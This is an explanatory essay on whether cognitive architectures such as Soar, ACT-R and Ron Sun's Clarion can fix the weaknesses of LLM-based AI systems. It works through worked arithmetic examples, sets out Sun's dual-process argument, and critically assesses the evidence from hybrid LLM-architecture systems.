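# Can cognitive architectures modelled on the human mind remedy the weaknesses of AI systems built on large language models?

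## What cognitive architectures are, and what language models are said to lack

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the mind's fixed structure that runs as a computer program. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such programs since the 1970s, mostly to explain how people remember, decide and solve problems. More recently, some of them have argued that AI systems built on large language models reason unreliably, remember poorly and connect only weakly with the world because those systems lack the structure of a human mind, and that a cognitive architecture could supply that structure. The main advocate of this view is Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

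A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Asked for the sum of 27 and 15, it will produce "42" because training has made that the most likely continuation, not because anyone wrote an addition procedure into it. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to write out its working at length before it answers. It might write that 7 and 5 make 12, note the carry, and then give the total. An agent is a system in which an LLM repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, so it could call a calculator, read off 42 and stop. The harness, or scaffold, is the ordinary software around the LLM in an agent: the loop, the tools, the stored memory and the checks. Fan and Lan (2026) observe in *From Cognitive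 Architectures to Language Agents* that this software increasingly defines what a language agent is.

### Newell's programme

The goal of modelling the whole mind in one program owes most to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research. Psychologists had mostly built a separate model for each task. In 1981, for instance, Richard Young and Tim O'Shea wrote a small set of working rules for column subtraction, an example Goldwater teaches in *Cognitive Modeling*. By deleting some of the rules, they could reproduce many of the mistakes children make. A more recent example, *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026), simulates how learners of single-digit sums shift from counting to remembering answers. Such a model may fit its task very well, but it doesn't explain how the same child reads a story or finds the way home.

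Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) argued that the mind works as a single system, and that many different small models fit the same experimental results, so the data do little to show which is right. He wanted theories that cover all of cognition at once, and he listed what they would have to explain, including flexible behaviour, action in real time, language, learning from experience, and how a nervous system could carry it all out. Herbert Simon, his longtime collaborator, expected unity to emerge instead from the study of many separate simulations.

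Newell's own candidate was Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom from the early 1980s. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cognitive architecture as the infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge and stays the same across tasks. This distinguishes it from a model of one task. It also differs from an ordinary program such as a spreadsheet, whose programmer can make it add 27 and 15 in any way that gives the right answer. An architecture removes much of that freedom because it fixes which memories exist, what kinds of step the system can take and how the system learns. Its users write the knowledge. The Soar manual separates the architecture, which all users share, from a Soar program, and the architecture alone cannot solve any problem.

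Much of the knowledge is written as production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The program checks the conditions against its current state. Such rules and facts are symbolic, meaning that they consist of discrete, readable units, whereas a neural network's knowledge is stored in numerical weights.

### One sum in Soar and in ACT-R

Laird wrote a Soar agent, *Arithmetic*, that works out sums like 27 + 15 column by column and uses none of the computer's own mathematical functions to reach its answers. If the agent can count but has no stored answer for 7 + 5, a simplified run goes as follows.

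Working memory holds the two numbers, their columns and the goal. In each cycle, Soar fires all the rules whose conditions match working memory at once. Some rules propose operators, which are single steps of thought or action such as "process the ones column". Other rules rate the proposals, and a fixed procedure then selects one. Here there is only one, so Soar selects it. Rules for applying the operator should now fire, but none covers 7 and 5, so the operator stays selected and nothing happens, which Soar treats as an impasse. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when rules propose several and the ratings don't settle which is best.

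At an impasse, Soar opens a substate, a temporary workspace for finding the missing knowledge. Older writing on Soar calls it a subgoal. The same cycle runs inside it with smaller operators. The agent starts at 7 and counts up five, through 8, 9, 10 and 11 to 12. It then passes back the instruction to write 2 and carry 1. That ends the impasse, and Soar discards the substate.

Soar then learns from the episode through a process called chunking. It traces back from the result to the items in the original state that the result depended on, and compiles them into a new rule. Here the rule would be roughly "if the operator is to process a column containing 7 and 5 with no carry, write 2 and carry 1". Soar processes the tens column in the same way, adding 2, 1 and the carry to get 4, so the answer is 42. When the agent later meets 47 + 35, the new rule fires immediately in the ones column and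 no impasse occurs. Laird notes that Soar doesn't use chunking where the decisions in the substate relied on numerical preferences, because the same reasoning might give a different result next time.

John Anderson developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University mainly to model human behaviour in detail. It divides knowledge into rules and facts, and stores each fact as a "chunk", a small record with named slots. (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.) The ACT-R tutorial (2011) represents the fact that 4 and 3 make 7 as a chunk with two slots for the addends and one for the sum. Rules cannot search these facts directly. They match only the contents of a few buffers, each of which holds one chunk at a time and connects the rules to another part of the system, such as the current goal, long-term memory, vision or the hands.

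For 27 + 15 the goal buffer would hold a chunk for the ones column with the digits 7 and 5. Suppose that two rules match it, one that tries to recall the answer and one that counts on from 7. ACT-R can fire only one rule at a time, so it needs a way to choose, and it chooses by utility. Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, explains an earlier version of the calculation, in which the value of a rule is

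V = pG − C

where p is the probability that firing the rule leads to the goal, G is what the goal is worth and C is the expected cost. Put in some invented numbers. If the answer is worth 20, and recall succeeds nine times in ten at a cost of 1, recall scores 17. Counting always works but costs 5, so it scores 15 and loses. For a young child whose recall succeeds only half the time, recall scores 9 and counting wins. Current ACT-R has replaced this estimate with a running record: as *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) explains, a rule's utility summarises the rewards that have followed its use, and some added noise means that the best-scoring rule doesn't always fire.

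When the recall rule fires, it places a request in the retrieval buffer for an addition fact with the addends 7 and 5. Long-term memory returns the chunk for 7 + 5 = 12. The speed of retrieval depends on the chunk's activation, a number that rises with recent and frequent use. The contents of the buffers have now changed, so a different rule matches. Because the sum is 10 or more, this rule writes the 2, records a carry of 1 and moves the goal to the tens column. Whitehill gives six rules that are enough to add numbers of any length this way.

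ACT-R can also merge steps with practice. It combines two rules that fire in succession into one, which removes the recall step between them, and the result is much like Soar's new rule for 7 and 5. But according to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, a newly merged rule in ACT-R starts with low utility and must be formed again many times before it replaces the old pair, while a Soar rule takes effect as soon as it is learned. To make Soar match human skill learning closely, researchers had to change it so that its rules also needed repeated learning.

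Each step in an ACT-R model has a duration, so the model predicts how long a person will take. Firing a rule takes about 50 milliseconds, and the tutorial's model counts from 2 to 4 in 0.3 simulated seconds. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, compared a model of this kind with students solving equations such as X + 4 + 3 = 13. The students spent about 400 milliseconds on each of the first three symbols and about 550 on the 3, where the model needs an extra rule and must recall that 4 + 3 = 7. A model is psychologically realistic when its inner processes, as well as its answers, match the evidence about people.

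Such realism supports ACT-R as a theory of people, but it may do little to make a machine useful. Laird compares ACT-R and Soar on this point. ACT-R has only a few small buffers, so a model must keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieving them, and developers of practical ACT-R agents end up adding special buffers for the task. Soar sets no limit on working memory, which makes complex agents easier to build but also makes Soar less likely to reproduce human limits on short-term memory.

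Both architectures need someone or something to provide their knowledge. Anderson held that intelligence is just the accumulation and tuning of many small units of knowledge, and estimated that skill at writing recursive programs takes about 500 rules. Estimates for competence in a language run to tens of thousands of rules. An LLM acquires broad knowledge from text without anyone writing rules, which is why Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, argues for combining LLMs with cognitive architectures. He concedes that the older architectures have fallen behind the technology and that LLMs could make them more than "laboratory toys".

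### Kinds of memory and kinds of process

In an exercise of Laird's, you imagine the word WOW, turn it upside down, and say when you last saw that person's sister. This uses four kinds of memory in a few seconds. Working memory holds what is currently in mind, here the instruction, the picture and the half-finished answer. Procedural memory holds skills, such as how to understand the sentence. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as what MOM means, as well as who your mother's sister is. Episodic memory holds past events, and is the only one of the four that contains your last meeting with your aunt.

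Soar stores events and facts separately. Its episodic memory automatically saves a snapshot of the current situation after every decision, whereas facts enter semantic memory only when the agent deliberately stores them. ACT-R has a single store for facts, which modellers have also used for some aspects of remembering events. Soar's *Arithmetic (with Semantic Memory)*, a variant of Laird's addition agent, works out digit sums by counting and can save them in semantic memory for later. The user can switch saving and retrieval on or off over runs of 5,000 or 10,000 problems to see what difference the memory makes.

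Psychologists also distinguish mental processes by whether people can report them. Implicit processes are automatic and hard to put into words. For example, people speak grammatically, but most could not write down the rules they follow. Explicit processes are deliberate, and people can state them, as when a pupil doing addition mutters "carry the one". Dual-process theory holds that the mind combines both kinds. Daniel Kahneman made it famous under the names System 1 and System 2, though researchers dispute how sharp the division is. Soar's chunking is one proposal for how slow, deliberate work becomes quick, automatic skill. Sun's own architecture, Clarion, has a neural level for implicit processes and a symbolic level for explicit ones, which makes it a neuro-symbolic system, one that combines a neural network with a symbolic part.

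### The shortcomings alleged in early 2024

In January 2024 Sun listed what he took to be fundamental shortcomings of systems centred on LLMs.

- Abstract reasoning and planning were limited. Sun described the test results on reasoning as mixed, and cited an assessment of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues in 2023 which found that the model lacked planning, working memory and the ability to backtrack.
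- Memory was limited. Most LLMs, on Sun's account, had no episodic memory and no working memory of the kind that psychologists describe.
- The systems lacked autonomy. They had no needs or motives of their own from which goals could arise, and so depended on prior knowledge or outside feedback for direction.
- They did not generalise as people do, that is, carry over what they had learned to new cases in a human way.
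- They were unreliable. They produced false or meaningless statements, and their behaviour could depart from human preferences and values.

Sun claimed that these faults often stem from taking too little account of human psychology. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because without it engineers could fix the faults by whatever means work, whether or not they resemble the human mind.

Sun's list describes the LLMs "currently existing" when he wrote it, and the studies he drew on date from 2022 and 2023. Reasoning models came into public use only later in 2024, and the harnesses around agents have grown a great deal since. Fan and Lan reviewed 42 specialised systems in July 2026 and found that they already had substantial parts of adaptive memory, recovery from failure and the learning of reusable skills, often with no documented influence from cognitive architectures. Any item on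 the list may therefore be out of date, though its age alone doesn't show that it is.

The word "embodied" has two senses in this argument. When Sun writes of psychology "embodied by" a cognitive architecture, he means that a program puts psychological findings into working form, as ACT-R does with findings about how quickly people recall a sum. In the other common sense, an embodied system has a body, with sensors and limbs, and acts in physical surroundings. Laird uses both senses when he describes Soar as an attempt to embody a theory of cognition and some Soar agents as embodied in robots. An architecture can embody a theory while running on a server without a camera or an arm. It remains an open question whether such a program has grounding, meaning whatever connects its words or symbols to the things they are about.

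Sun claims that language models have certain faults, attributes those faults to a cause, and proposes a remedy. Any of these steps could be wrong, so it is best to assess each one separately.

Showing whether each weakness remains requires evidence from the systems of late 2026, and the answer may be different for arithmetic or planning than for memory.

Adding a component with the right name isn't enough to supply what a language model lacks. Fan and Lan point out that "memory" may be a log of events in one agent and a searchable store or a library of skills in another, each with different effects on behaviour. None of the systems in their sample reproduced Soar's full sequence, in which a specific kind of impasse opens an isolated substate and the solution becomes a new rule. They consider the sequence worth testing, but don't claim it would do better than what agents use now.

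The added structure may not need to be human-like. An agent might need a reliable record of past events, but not one that fades as human memory does. If a plain database and a checking program fix the weaknesses as well as a human-like architecture would, then Sun would be right that LLMs need more structure around them, but wrong to look for it in the human mind.

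## The argument for a dual-process architecture

Ron Sun's remedy starts from a comparison. A language model, he argues, is like a person who has only intuition, and what it needs is the deliberate thinking that people have as well. Sun first made this case in January 2024. That October, in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024), he reduced it to four propositions:

1. LLMs correspond to human intuition and instinct.
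2. A model of the whole mind also needs explicit, symbolic processes.
3. Dual-process cognitive architectures can supply those processes and so fundamentally enhance LLMs.
4. LLMs can in turn enhance the architectures, which know too little and cannot hold a conversation.

A psychologist could accept that LLMs improve cognitive architectures as models of people and still doubt that those architectures improve LLMs. In *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (2025), which specifies a version of Clarion rebuilt around LLMs, Sun argues most strongly for the first claim. He is more cautious about the benefit to AI, writing that the combination "may, in some way, also help" to produce more capable systems.

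### Language models as intuition

Sun uses "intuition" to mean a judgement that a person reaches without conscious reasoning, as when recognising a face. He uses "instinct" to mean an action taken without deliberation, whether inborn or learned, so a driver's reflex to brake would count.

People acquire most of their intuition through repeated experience. Intuition works by association and similarity, uses statistical patterns, follows rules only loosely and needs no step-by-step control. Sun argues that LLMs have all these properties. Their training text is also full of human judgement about how objects behave and how people react. A single sentence carries little of this judgement, but a vast number of sentences from many sources may carry a great deal. On this view, learning to predict the next word gives a model a general feel for the world.

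Sun backs the comparison with experiments in which LLMs share people's biases. In 2023, Han and colleagues asked a model to judge whether a property of some things extends to others. Like people, it tended to generalise more readily from typical examples (a fact about robins seems a better guide to birds than a fact about penguins). Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that a model, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable. Marjieh and colleagues gave a text-only model colours as numeric codes. Its judgements of which colours are alike correlated with people's at between 0.6 and 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

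He also cites a test of whether LLMs keep track of other people's mistaken beliefs. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 short stories in 16 versions each. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and after he leaves the room Anna moves it to a basket. The story ends with Sean going to get the book, and the reader must fill in where he goes to get it. The right answer is the box, because Sean doesn't know the book was moved. In other versions he watches Anna move it, and the right answer is the basket. A 2022 version of GPT-3 gave the higher probability to the right place in 74.5% of the passages. People filled in the right word 82.7% of the time.

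Sun takes these figures to show that people and LLMs are imperfect in similar ways. Trott and colleagues, however, inferred that people rely on something besides exposure to language, because people reacted much more strongly than GPT-3 to whether Sean had seen the move, and the model's probabilities did not fully predict people's answers. Human accuracy also depends on which participants are included. The researchers excluded 543 of their 1,156 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. When they kept everyone who had named one of the two places, human accuracy fell to 73.1%, just below the model's, though they consider the stricter sample a better guide to attentive readers.

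Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 open-weight models. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The best again reached 74.5%, the average was 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and no model fully accounted for the human answers. The models were fairly small, so the result doesn't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do. One finding does fit Sun's view. Both people and models are more inclined to expect a mistaken belief after "John thinks" than after a sentence in which John looks for the object, and the size of this bias in people falls within the models' range. This bias seems like the sort of unreflective habit that a person could absorb from language.

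However, neither study separates intuition from deliberation. The 2022 participants read at their own pace, so the 82.7% comes from people who could stop and think. If LLMs capture intuition specifically, they should match hurried or distracted people more closely than unhurried ones, but if they are just weaker readers, they should fall short of both groups. Distinguishing these explanations would require human answers under time pressure, which Trott's group did not collect.

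A sceptic may say that LLMs only imitate intuitive behaviour. Sun responds by discussing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that giving the right answers doesn't amount to understanding. Sun objects that the man would be far too slow to give convincing answers, so the thought experiment doesn't show that such behaviour can occur without understanding. If billions of people, each acting as one node of a neural network, did pass for a Chinese speaker, Sun would say that the whole group understood Chinese. Searle was arguing about what is possible in principle, so the objection about speed may not persuade people who share his view. The dispute matters little to engineers, since a system that reliably acts on good hunches is useful whether or not it understands.

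### Why add a symbolic part

Kahneman's version of dual-process theory contrasts fast thinking with slow. Sun's version, which he has developed since the late 1980s, separates the two kinds of process mainly by how they represent knowledge. Explicit processes work precisely on discrete symbols, while implicit processes work approximately on distributed representations, in which many numbers together stand for one concept. Implicit processes can therefore be slow, as when an intuition takes all night to form.

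Sun puts LLMs on the implicit side because they don't follow rules of inference rigorously. He cites a 2021 study by Betz and colleagues, whose models often chose the inference that shared the most words with the question. People make similar mistakes, but educated people can suppress them, for instance when they prove a theorem. He accepts that LLMs can handle some structure, but human intuition can too, as ordinary speech shows, so he sees no need to credit LLMs with more than implicit processes.

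In October 2024 he said that larger models might outgrow the limit. He recalled that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked intuition, and that the computer Deep Blue had proved him wrong largely by brute calculation. Size might make up for what LLMs lack in the same way. But he added that engineers should not train all symbolic processing into LLMs even if they could, because people want to be able to follow, explain and control what a system does, and LLMs make that difficult. A system that worked fully as a human mind does would also have to monitor its own thinking, adapt without extensive retraining and learn from a single example. In his view, LLMs can do none of these.

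This addition changes which evidence matters. Better reasoning by LLMs would weaken a case based on their poor reasoning, but not one based on control and explanation. Sun's 2025 reply to the success of reasoning models is that a trained logician's intuition can be excellent too. Supporters of the case based on control and explanation have to show that a symbolic part provides both when most of the system's knowledge sits in an LLM. Whether it does depends on how the two parts work together.

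### How Clarion works

Clarion (Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction On-line) has four subsystems, each with a top level for explicit processes and a bottom level for implicit ones. The table shows what the levels contain in the 2025 version.

| Subsystem | What it does | Top level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-centred | Chooses actions, including mental ones | Rules for action | LLM that chooses actions by instinct |
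| Non-action-centred | Reasons and remembers | Facts in plain language, with an inference engine | LLM that reasons by intuition |
| Motivational | Supplies reasons to act | Goals | Drives, which an LLM may activate |
| Metacognitive | Monitors and regulates the others | Explicit knowledge about control | LLM that reflects on past attempts |

Processing in Clarion begins with the drives, basic motives such as achievement and affiliation. The current situation activates some of them, the metacognitive subsystem selects a goal that would satisfy them, and the action subsystem chooses actions to reach that goal. The action subsystem can also pass a question to the non-action-centred subsystem (the reasoning subsystem, for short), so reasoning usually serves action. The system learns from a reward set by how well the outcome satisfies the drives.

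In the original Clarion, the bottom level consisted of small neural networks, and the top level of rules that connected "chunk nodes". A chunk node stands for a concept, whereas a chunk in Soar is a learned rule and a chunk in ACT-R is a record of a fact. Each node is linked to a set of microfeatures in the bottom level. The node for a knife might connect to features for metal, thin and sharp. In what Sun calls top-down activation, a rule activates the node, which then activates its features. In bottom-up activation, the networks activate the features, which then activate the node.

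The action networks learned by trial and error through Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and corrects its estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action available there, γ discounts future rewards and α sets the size of the correction. In one of Clarion's test tasks, an agent steers through a minefield. Suppose it values a left turn at 0.5, turns left, receives no reward yet and reaches a position where it values the best action at 0.9. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.531. After thousands of such corrections the agent may steer well, but its weights contain no rule that a person could read.

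Clarion extracts readable rules from the bottom level's successes. According to *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026), when an action from the bottom level succeeds, the agent constructs a rule with the current situation as its condition and that action as its conclusion. For example, the first rule might be "if the goal is a knife, the house is unfamiliar and it is evening, go to the kitchen". When the rule succeeds, Clarion uses statistics on the rule's performance to test whether it can remove a condition. It can probably remove "it is evening". If it also removed "the goal is a knife", the agent would go to the kitchen whatever it needed, the rule would start to fail, and Clarion would return to the previous version. If a failing rule has no previous version, Clarion deletes it.

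Sun calls this bottom-up learning. In most models of skill, including ACT-R's, a learner instead starts with stated facts and turns them into skill through practice. Clarion allows for that too, by training the bottom level on knowledge from the top, but it also covers people who acquire a skill first and work out the rule afterwards. Sun reports from his earlier experiments that the two levels together learn faster, perform better, transfer more to new tasks, and fit human data on skill learning and creative problem solving more accurately.

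Sun claims that Clarion explains a wider range of psychological data than any other architecture, but according to *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, it has in practice simulated fewer human behaviours than ACT-R.

### Language models in the bottom level

By 2025 Sun thought Clarion's networks were too small to hold anything like a person's implicit knowledge. He considered several roles for an LLM, such as translating between English and Clarion's internal code, describing what a camera sees, or serving as a memory store. He preferred the broadest option, in which LLMs do all the implicit work. Each is fine-tuned for its own job, so one supplies intuition to the reasoning subsystem and another supplies instinct to the action subsystem.

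The two levels need a common medium. They could exchange microfeatures, as before, or embeddings (the lists of numbers LLMs use to represent text internally), but Sun chose ordinary language as the most natural for LLMs. Top-down activation becomes a prompt from the top level, and bottom-up activation becomes the text the LLM produces in response. He compares this exchange to an inner dialogue in which a person's explicit mind repeatedly questions the implicit one.

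At each step the action subsystem either applies an explicit rule, if one fits, or prompts its LLM. It chooses at random, with odds that depend on how well each level has performed. For instance, if the rules had succeeded twice as often as the LLM, a simple scheme would use them two times in three. The reasoning subsystem runs both levels at once and pools the results, which an LLM or an inference engine may then combine into one answer.

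A random choice between a rule and the LLM may suit a model of people, who often fail to act on what they know. But it fits poorly with the demand for control, because an agent with a sound rule will sometimes follow the LLM instead, unless the rule is almost certain to be chosen.

### Fetching a knife

Sun illustrates the design with an agent in an unfamiliar house. Someone says to it, "could you bring me a knife?"

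The top level of the action subsystem searches its rules and finds none that apply to this house. It also prompts the action LLM, which wasn't trained on this house either and outputs only that the agent should think about the problem. The action subsystem therefore passes the goal and the record of events so far to the reasoning subsystem through working memory. The explicit facts in that subsystem don't help. The reasoning LLM wasn't trained on this house, but its training covers houses in general, and it suggests the kitchen. This suggestion returns through working memory, and the action subsystem selects going to the kitchen. Once there, the agent repeats this cycle to decide where to look, until it finds a knife and delivers it.

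Delivery satisfies a drive such as achievement, and the metacognitive subsystem converts that satisfaction into a reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the action LLM. Clarion also extracts rules from the successful attempt for the top level, where they can later help explain the agent's behaviour. If the agent had failed and could try again, the metacognitive LLM would have reviewed the attempt and described what went wrong, so that the action subsystem could use the description next time.

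The symbolic level contributes no knowledge to this search. The rules in one subsystem and the facts in the other both fail, and the idea of looking in the kitchen comes from an LLM. Clarion contributes the routing of questions between the parts and the rules it learns afterwards. An ordinary LLM agent would probably have gone to the kitchen too, so the example shows how the parts fit together but not that an agent needs them.

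### What the papers demonstrate

Nobody ran the knife example as an experiment. Sun's three papers specify designs and work through illustrations, but they do not benchmark Clarion against the same LLMs on their own or against a simpler agent. For evidence that neural and symbolic parts help each other, Sun relies on his earlier work with small networks and on other people's systems. One of these, published by Trinh and colleagues in 2024, solves Olympiad geometry problems by pairing a language model with a symbolic deduction engine. It is good evidence that a symbolic component can help, but the engine applies the rules of geometry and is not based on a theory of how the mind works.

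The closest thing to a test is a puzzle in the January 2024 paper. Sun asked an LLM how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others, and told it to assume three dimensions. The model failed, so he added that the task had a simple solution and asked for it in fewer than 30 words. The model then correctly answered that the trees should go at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Sun wrote that this "arguably shows" the importance of symbolic processes in guiding LLMs.

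It is hard to agree, because a person typed two more sentences of English and no rule, logic engine or architecture took part. Sun might reply that the person was playing the role of the top level, which writes such prompts in his design. But the hint said that a simple solution existed, and a top level could not have known this without already knowing something about the answer. The puzzle is also a single case with one reported outcome for each prompt. An LLM's output varies from run to run, so the first prompt might have worked on a second try.

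Sun returns to the puzzle in 2025 and describes how the new Clarion would handle it, but he doesn't report running the system on it. The reasoning subsystem would prompt its LLM to use several methods, such as analogy and divide-and-conquer, then merge the results and repeat if the solution was not good enough.

Much of what the 2025 version does while it works comes from earlier LLM agents, which Sun cites. It reasons about the task between actions, as in ReAct, by Yao and colleagues, and reviews its failed attempts, as in Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues. It selects memories by importance, relevance and recency, following Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents*. Its set of reasoning methods comes from OlaGPT, by Xie and colleagues, who had drawn on cognitive architectures.

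Apart from these borrowed steps, the parts specific to Clarion are the drives that supply its goals and rewards, the division into subsystems with two levels each, the weighted random choice between the rules and the LLM, and the learning between levels in both directions. Explicit reasoning is not specific to Clarion, because Sun allows practically any inference engine to do it, including a production system or a theorem prover. A fair trial of Clarion would therefore compare it with an agent that already has the borrowed steps.

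Learning between levels may be the most valuable of Clarion's own parts, since an agent that turned its successes into readable rules would let people see what it had learned. It is also difficult, because the design calls for fine-tuning LLMs while the agent works, and training a network on new cases can damage what it learned before. Sun gives this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as one reason to stop using the old small networks, but he doesn't explain how the LLM version would avoid it. He does allow the top level to put its knowledge into prompts instead, which avoids the damage but passes nothing permanently into the implicit level.

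### Does the psychological evidence carry over?

Sun concedes that other researchers have combined LLMs with cognitive architectures, but claims that his combination has more theory and more psychological validation behind it. That validation consists mostly of simulations in which the original Clarion reproduced data from experiments on people. In 2025 he listed this validation among the advantages of the new version of Clarion over an LLM alone. He also said that the new version keeps the divisions between implicit and explicit processes, between action and reasoning, and between motivation and metacognition.

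The claim is reasonable for divisions as broad as these, because the evidence that people have both implicit and explicit processes still holds when a modeller changes the program that represents one of them. But the simulations also tested whether the original model matched people's pattern of errors and speed of learning. In process-control experiments, for example, people learn to run a simulated system such as a factory, and they often improve before they can say what they are doing. A small network that starts with no knowledge and learns from the same trials can plausibly reproduce that gradual improvement. An LLM starts with a great deal of knowledge, possibly including the published experiment, and might succeed at once or improve for other reasons. Its errors and speed of learning would therefore be different.

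The distinction between the levels has also become less clear. In the original Clarion, the bottom level could not put anything into words, which made it a good model of knowledge that people cannot report. An LLM can produce text about anything, and Sun even suggests prompting it to state rules for the top level. Both levels now work with sentences, since the top level holds facts in plain language and the bottom level is an LLM.

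Sun would answer that an LLM's knowledge is still hidden in its weights, and that people too can voice a hunch without knowing where it came from. He also expects LLMs to make Clarion more realistic, because they behave in plausibly human ways in complex situations that the old networks could not handle. Both are good reasons to try replacing those networks with LLMs. However, Sun does not report rerunning the old simulations with LLMs in the bottom level, which would be necessary to find out whether the new Clarion still fits the human data.

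Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, tested part of the new design by placing a language model in the bottom level and extracting rules from it. They used SBERT, which converts text into vectors, and regard it as a first step towards a true LLM. They added a small network that predicts from an essay whether its writer scores high or low on openness to experience, a standard personality trait. In each correctly classified essay, they masked every run of a few words in turn and measured how much the network's error grew. The phrases whose masking increased the error most became the rules. If an essay contains a phrase close enough to one of them, that rule counts as a vote for high or low openness. They then deleted rules that often failed and, in one case, generalised others by masking single words.

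Killian and Sun describe three set-ups in which adding the rules helped. Correct predictions rose from 311 to 315 out of 494 essays in the first, from 294 to 298 out of 494 in the second, and from 154 to 156 out of 247 in the third. Each gain is less than one percentage point, and the three set-ups were chosen as examples of success. Even if the rules never turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, a gain of four is no more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin. They call the results preliminary and put more weight on explanation, since a matching phrase gives a readable reason for a prediction. But the rules covered only 17%, 22% and 47% of the essays, so most predictions in every set-up had no such reason.

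The experiment also leaves the psychological question open because it measured accuracy against the writers' personality labels and did not compare the system with people doing the same task. Killian and Sun plan to use larger datasets and full LLMs such as Llama and DeepSeek.

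## Joining language models to Soar and ACT-R

Researchers who join language models to Soar and ACT-R mostly claim less than Sun does. They treat the architectures as a source of tested parts, such as long-term memory, a fixed procedure for choosing the next step, and rules that people can read. The LLM supplies fluent language and broad knowledge. An engineer can use Soar's decision cycle in this way without deciding whether an LLM resembles human intuition.

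In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) rated LLMs and cognitive architectures on ten abilities. They judged LLMs strong in language and world knowledge, but rarely or never able to learn or manage memory. Cognitive architectures got top marks for reasoning, managing memory and not making things up, but low marks for language and world knowledge. The ratings are the researchers' own summary. They also predate reasoning models, so the low marks LLMs got for reasoning and planning may no longer apply.

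Romero and colleagues describe three patterns for combining LLMs with cognitive architectures. In the modular pattern, an LLM takes over some modules of an architecture, or an architecture feeds its memories into an LLM's prompts. In the agency pattern, many small agents work together, some running on LLMs and others on symbolic rules. In the neuro-symbolic pattern, which follows Clarion, the system extracts rules from an LLM and uses them to guide the LLM's prompts.

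In one of their examples of the modular pattern, a bus passenger asks when the next bus to "downtown" leaves. The LLM turns the question into a search for buses to downtown and writes a symbolic version of it. The architecture compares this with its memory, which records that today is Saturday and that the passenger goes downtown to work on weekdays and to the gym at weekends. A rule combines these facts and returns "gym", and the LLM then searches for buses to the gym.

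An LLM could not have learned the passenger's habits from training, because they are private. However, the task only needs a record of past trips and a way to look them up. A harness that pasted the same record into the prompt would probably do as well, so the example doesn't show that the record belongs in a cognitive architecture.

### The language model as a source of knowledge

An obvious place to use an LLM in Soar is at an impasse, where the LLM could supply the knowledge Soar is missing. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommender system that works this way. Soar suspends its own reasoning, sends the LLM a description of the impasse and receives a solution. Chunking then turns the solution into a permanent production rule.

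This arrangement uses the LLM once for each piece of knowledge and produces a rule that people can read. But a permanent rule needs the right conditions. Chunking normally finds them by tracing Soar's own reasoning, and Soar has no trace of how an LLM reached its answer. If the LLM recommends a documentary to a user who likes history and lives in Leeds, the answer alone doesn't show whether the new rule should test for the interest in history, the city or both. A rule built on a bad answer would also be hard to remove, because it prevents the impasse that would have sent the question back to the LLM.

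The agent therefore needs to check answers before it stores them. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such strategy, STARS, which Kirk, Wray and Laird developed. The agent analyses the LLM's responses, repairs them and selects those that fit its own situation. For example, a household robot might ask what to do with a dirty mug and receive two answers, "put it in the dishwasher" and "put it in the sink". If the kitchen has no dishwasher, the robot can reject the first answer by consulting its record of the room. It could then ask a person to confirm the second, which takes the person less effort than giving full instructions. The robot can check only what it can represent. If its symbols did not include antiques, it would not catch an answer that was wrong because the mug was an antique.

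*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a similar division of labour for a robot agent built on Soar. The LLM would translate between people's words and symbols and provide common-sense knowledge, while the Soar agent would plan, control the robot and learn. The agent runs in a simulator called AI2-Thor, but the project had done little to connect it to an LLM when the paper was written.

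Two of the LLM's three jobs in that plan are translation, which can introduce errors. Romero and colleagues showed ChatGPT one worked example and asked it to turn an English description of a scene into symbolic facts. The description was of a busy street with a clock tower in the background and shops and restaurants on both sides. ChatGPT correctly recorded that the street has a clock tower and that the tower has a clock face, but it also recorded that the tower stands to the left of the street, which was not in the description.

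Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the output was "not entirely accurate", but they count it as evidence that LLMs can extract relations between objects. It does show that a 2023 LLM could do this. But they wanted such facts to help people with visual impairments find their way. A reader can allow for a vague sentence, whereas a rule that matches "to the left of" treats it as exactly true and could send the pedestrian the wrong way.

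### The language model as a writer of rules

The older architectures also need someone to write their rules, which is slow. Even filling a jug with water takes two rules in Soar, one to propose the action and one to carry it out. An LLM that could write rules from plain English would remove much of this work.

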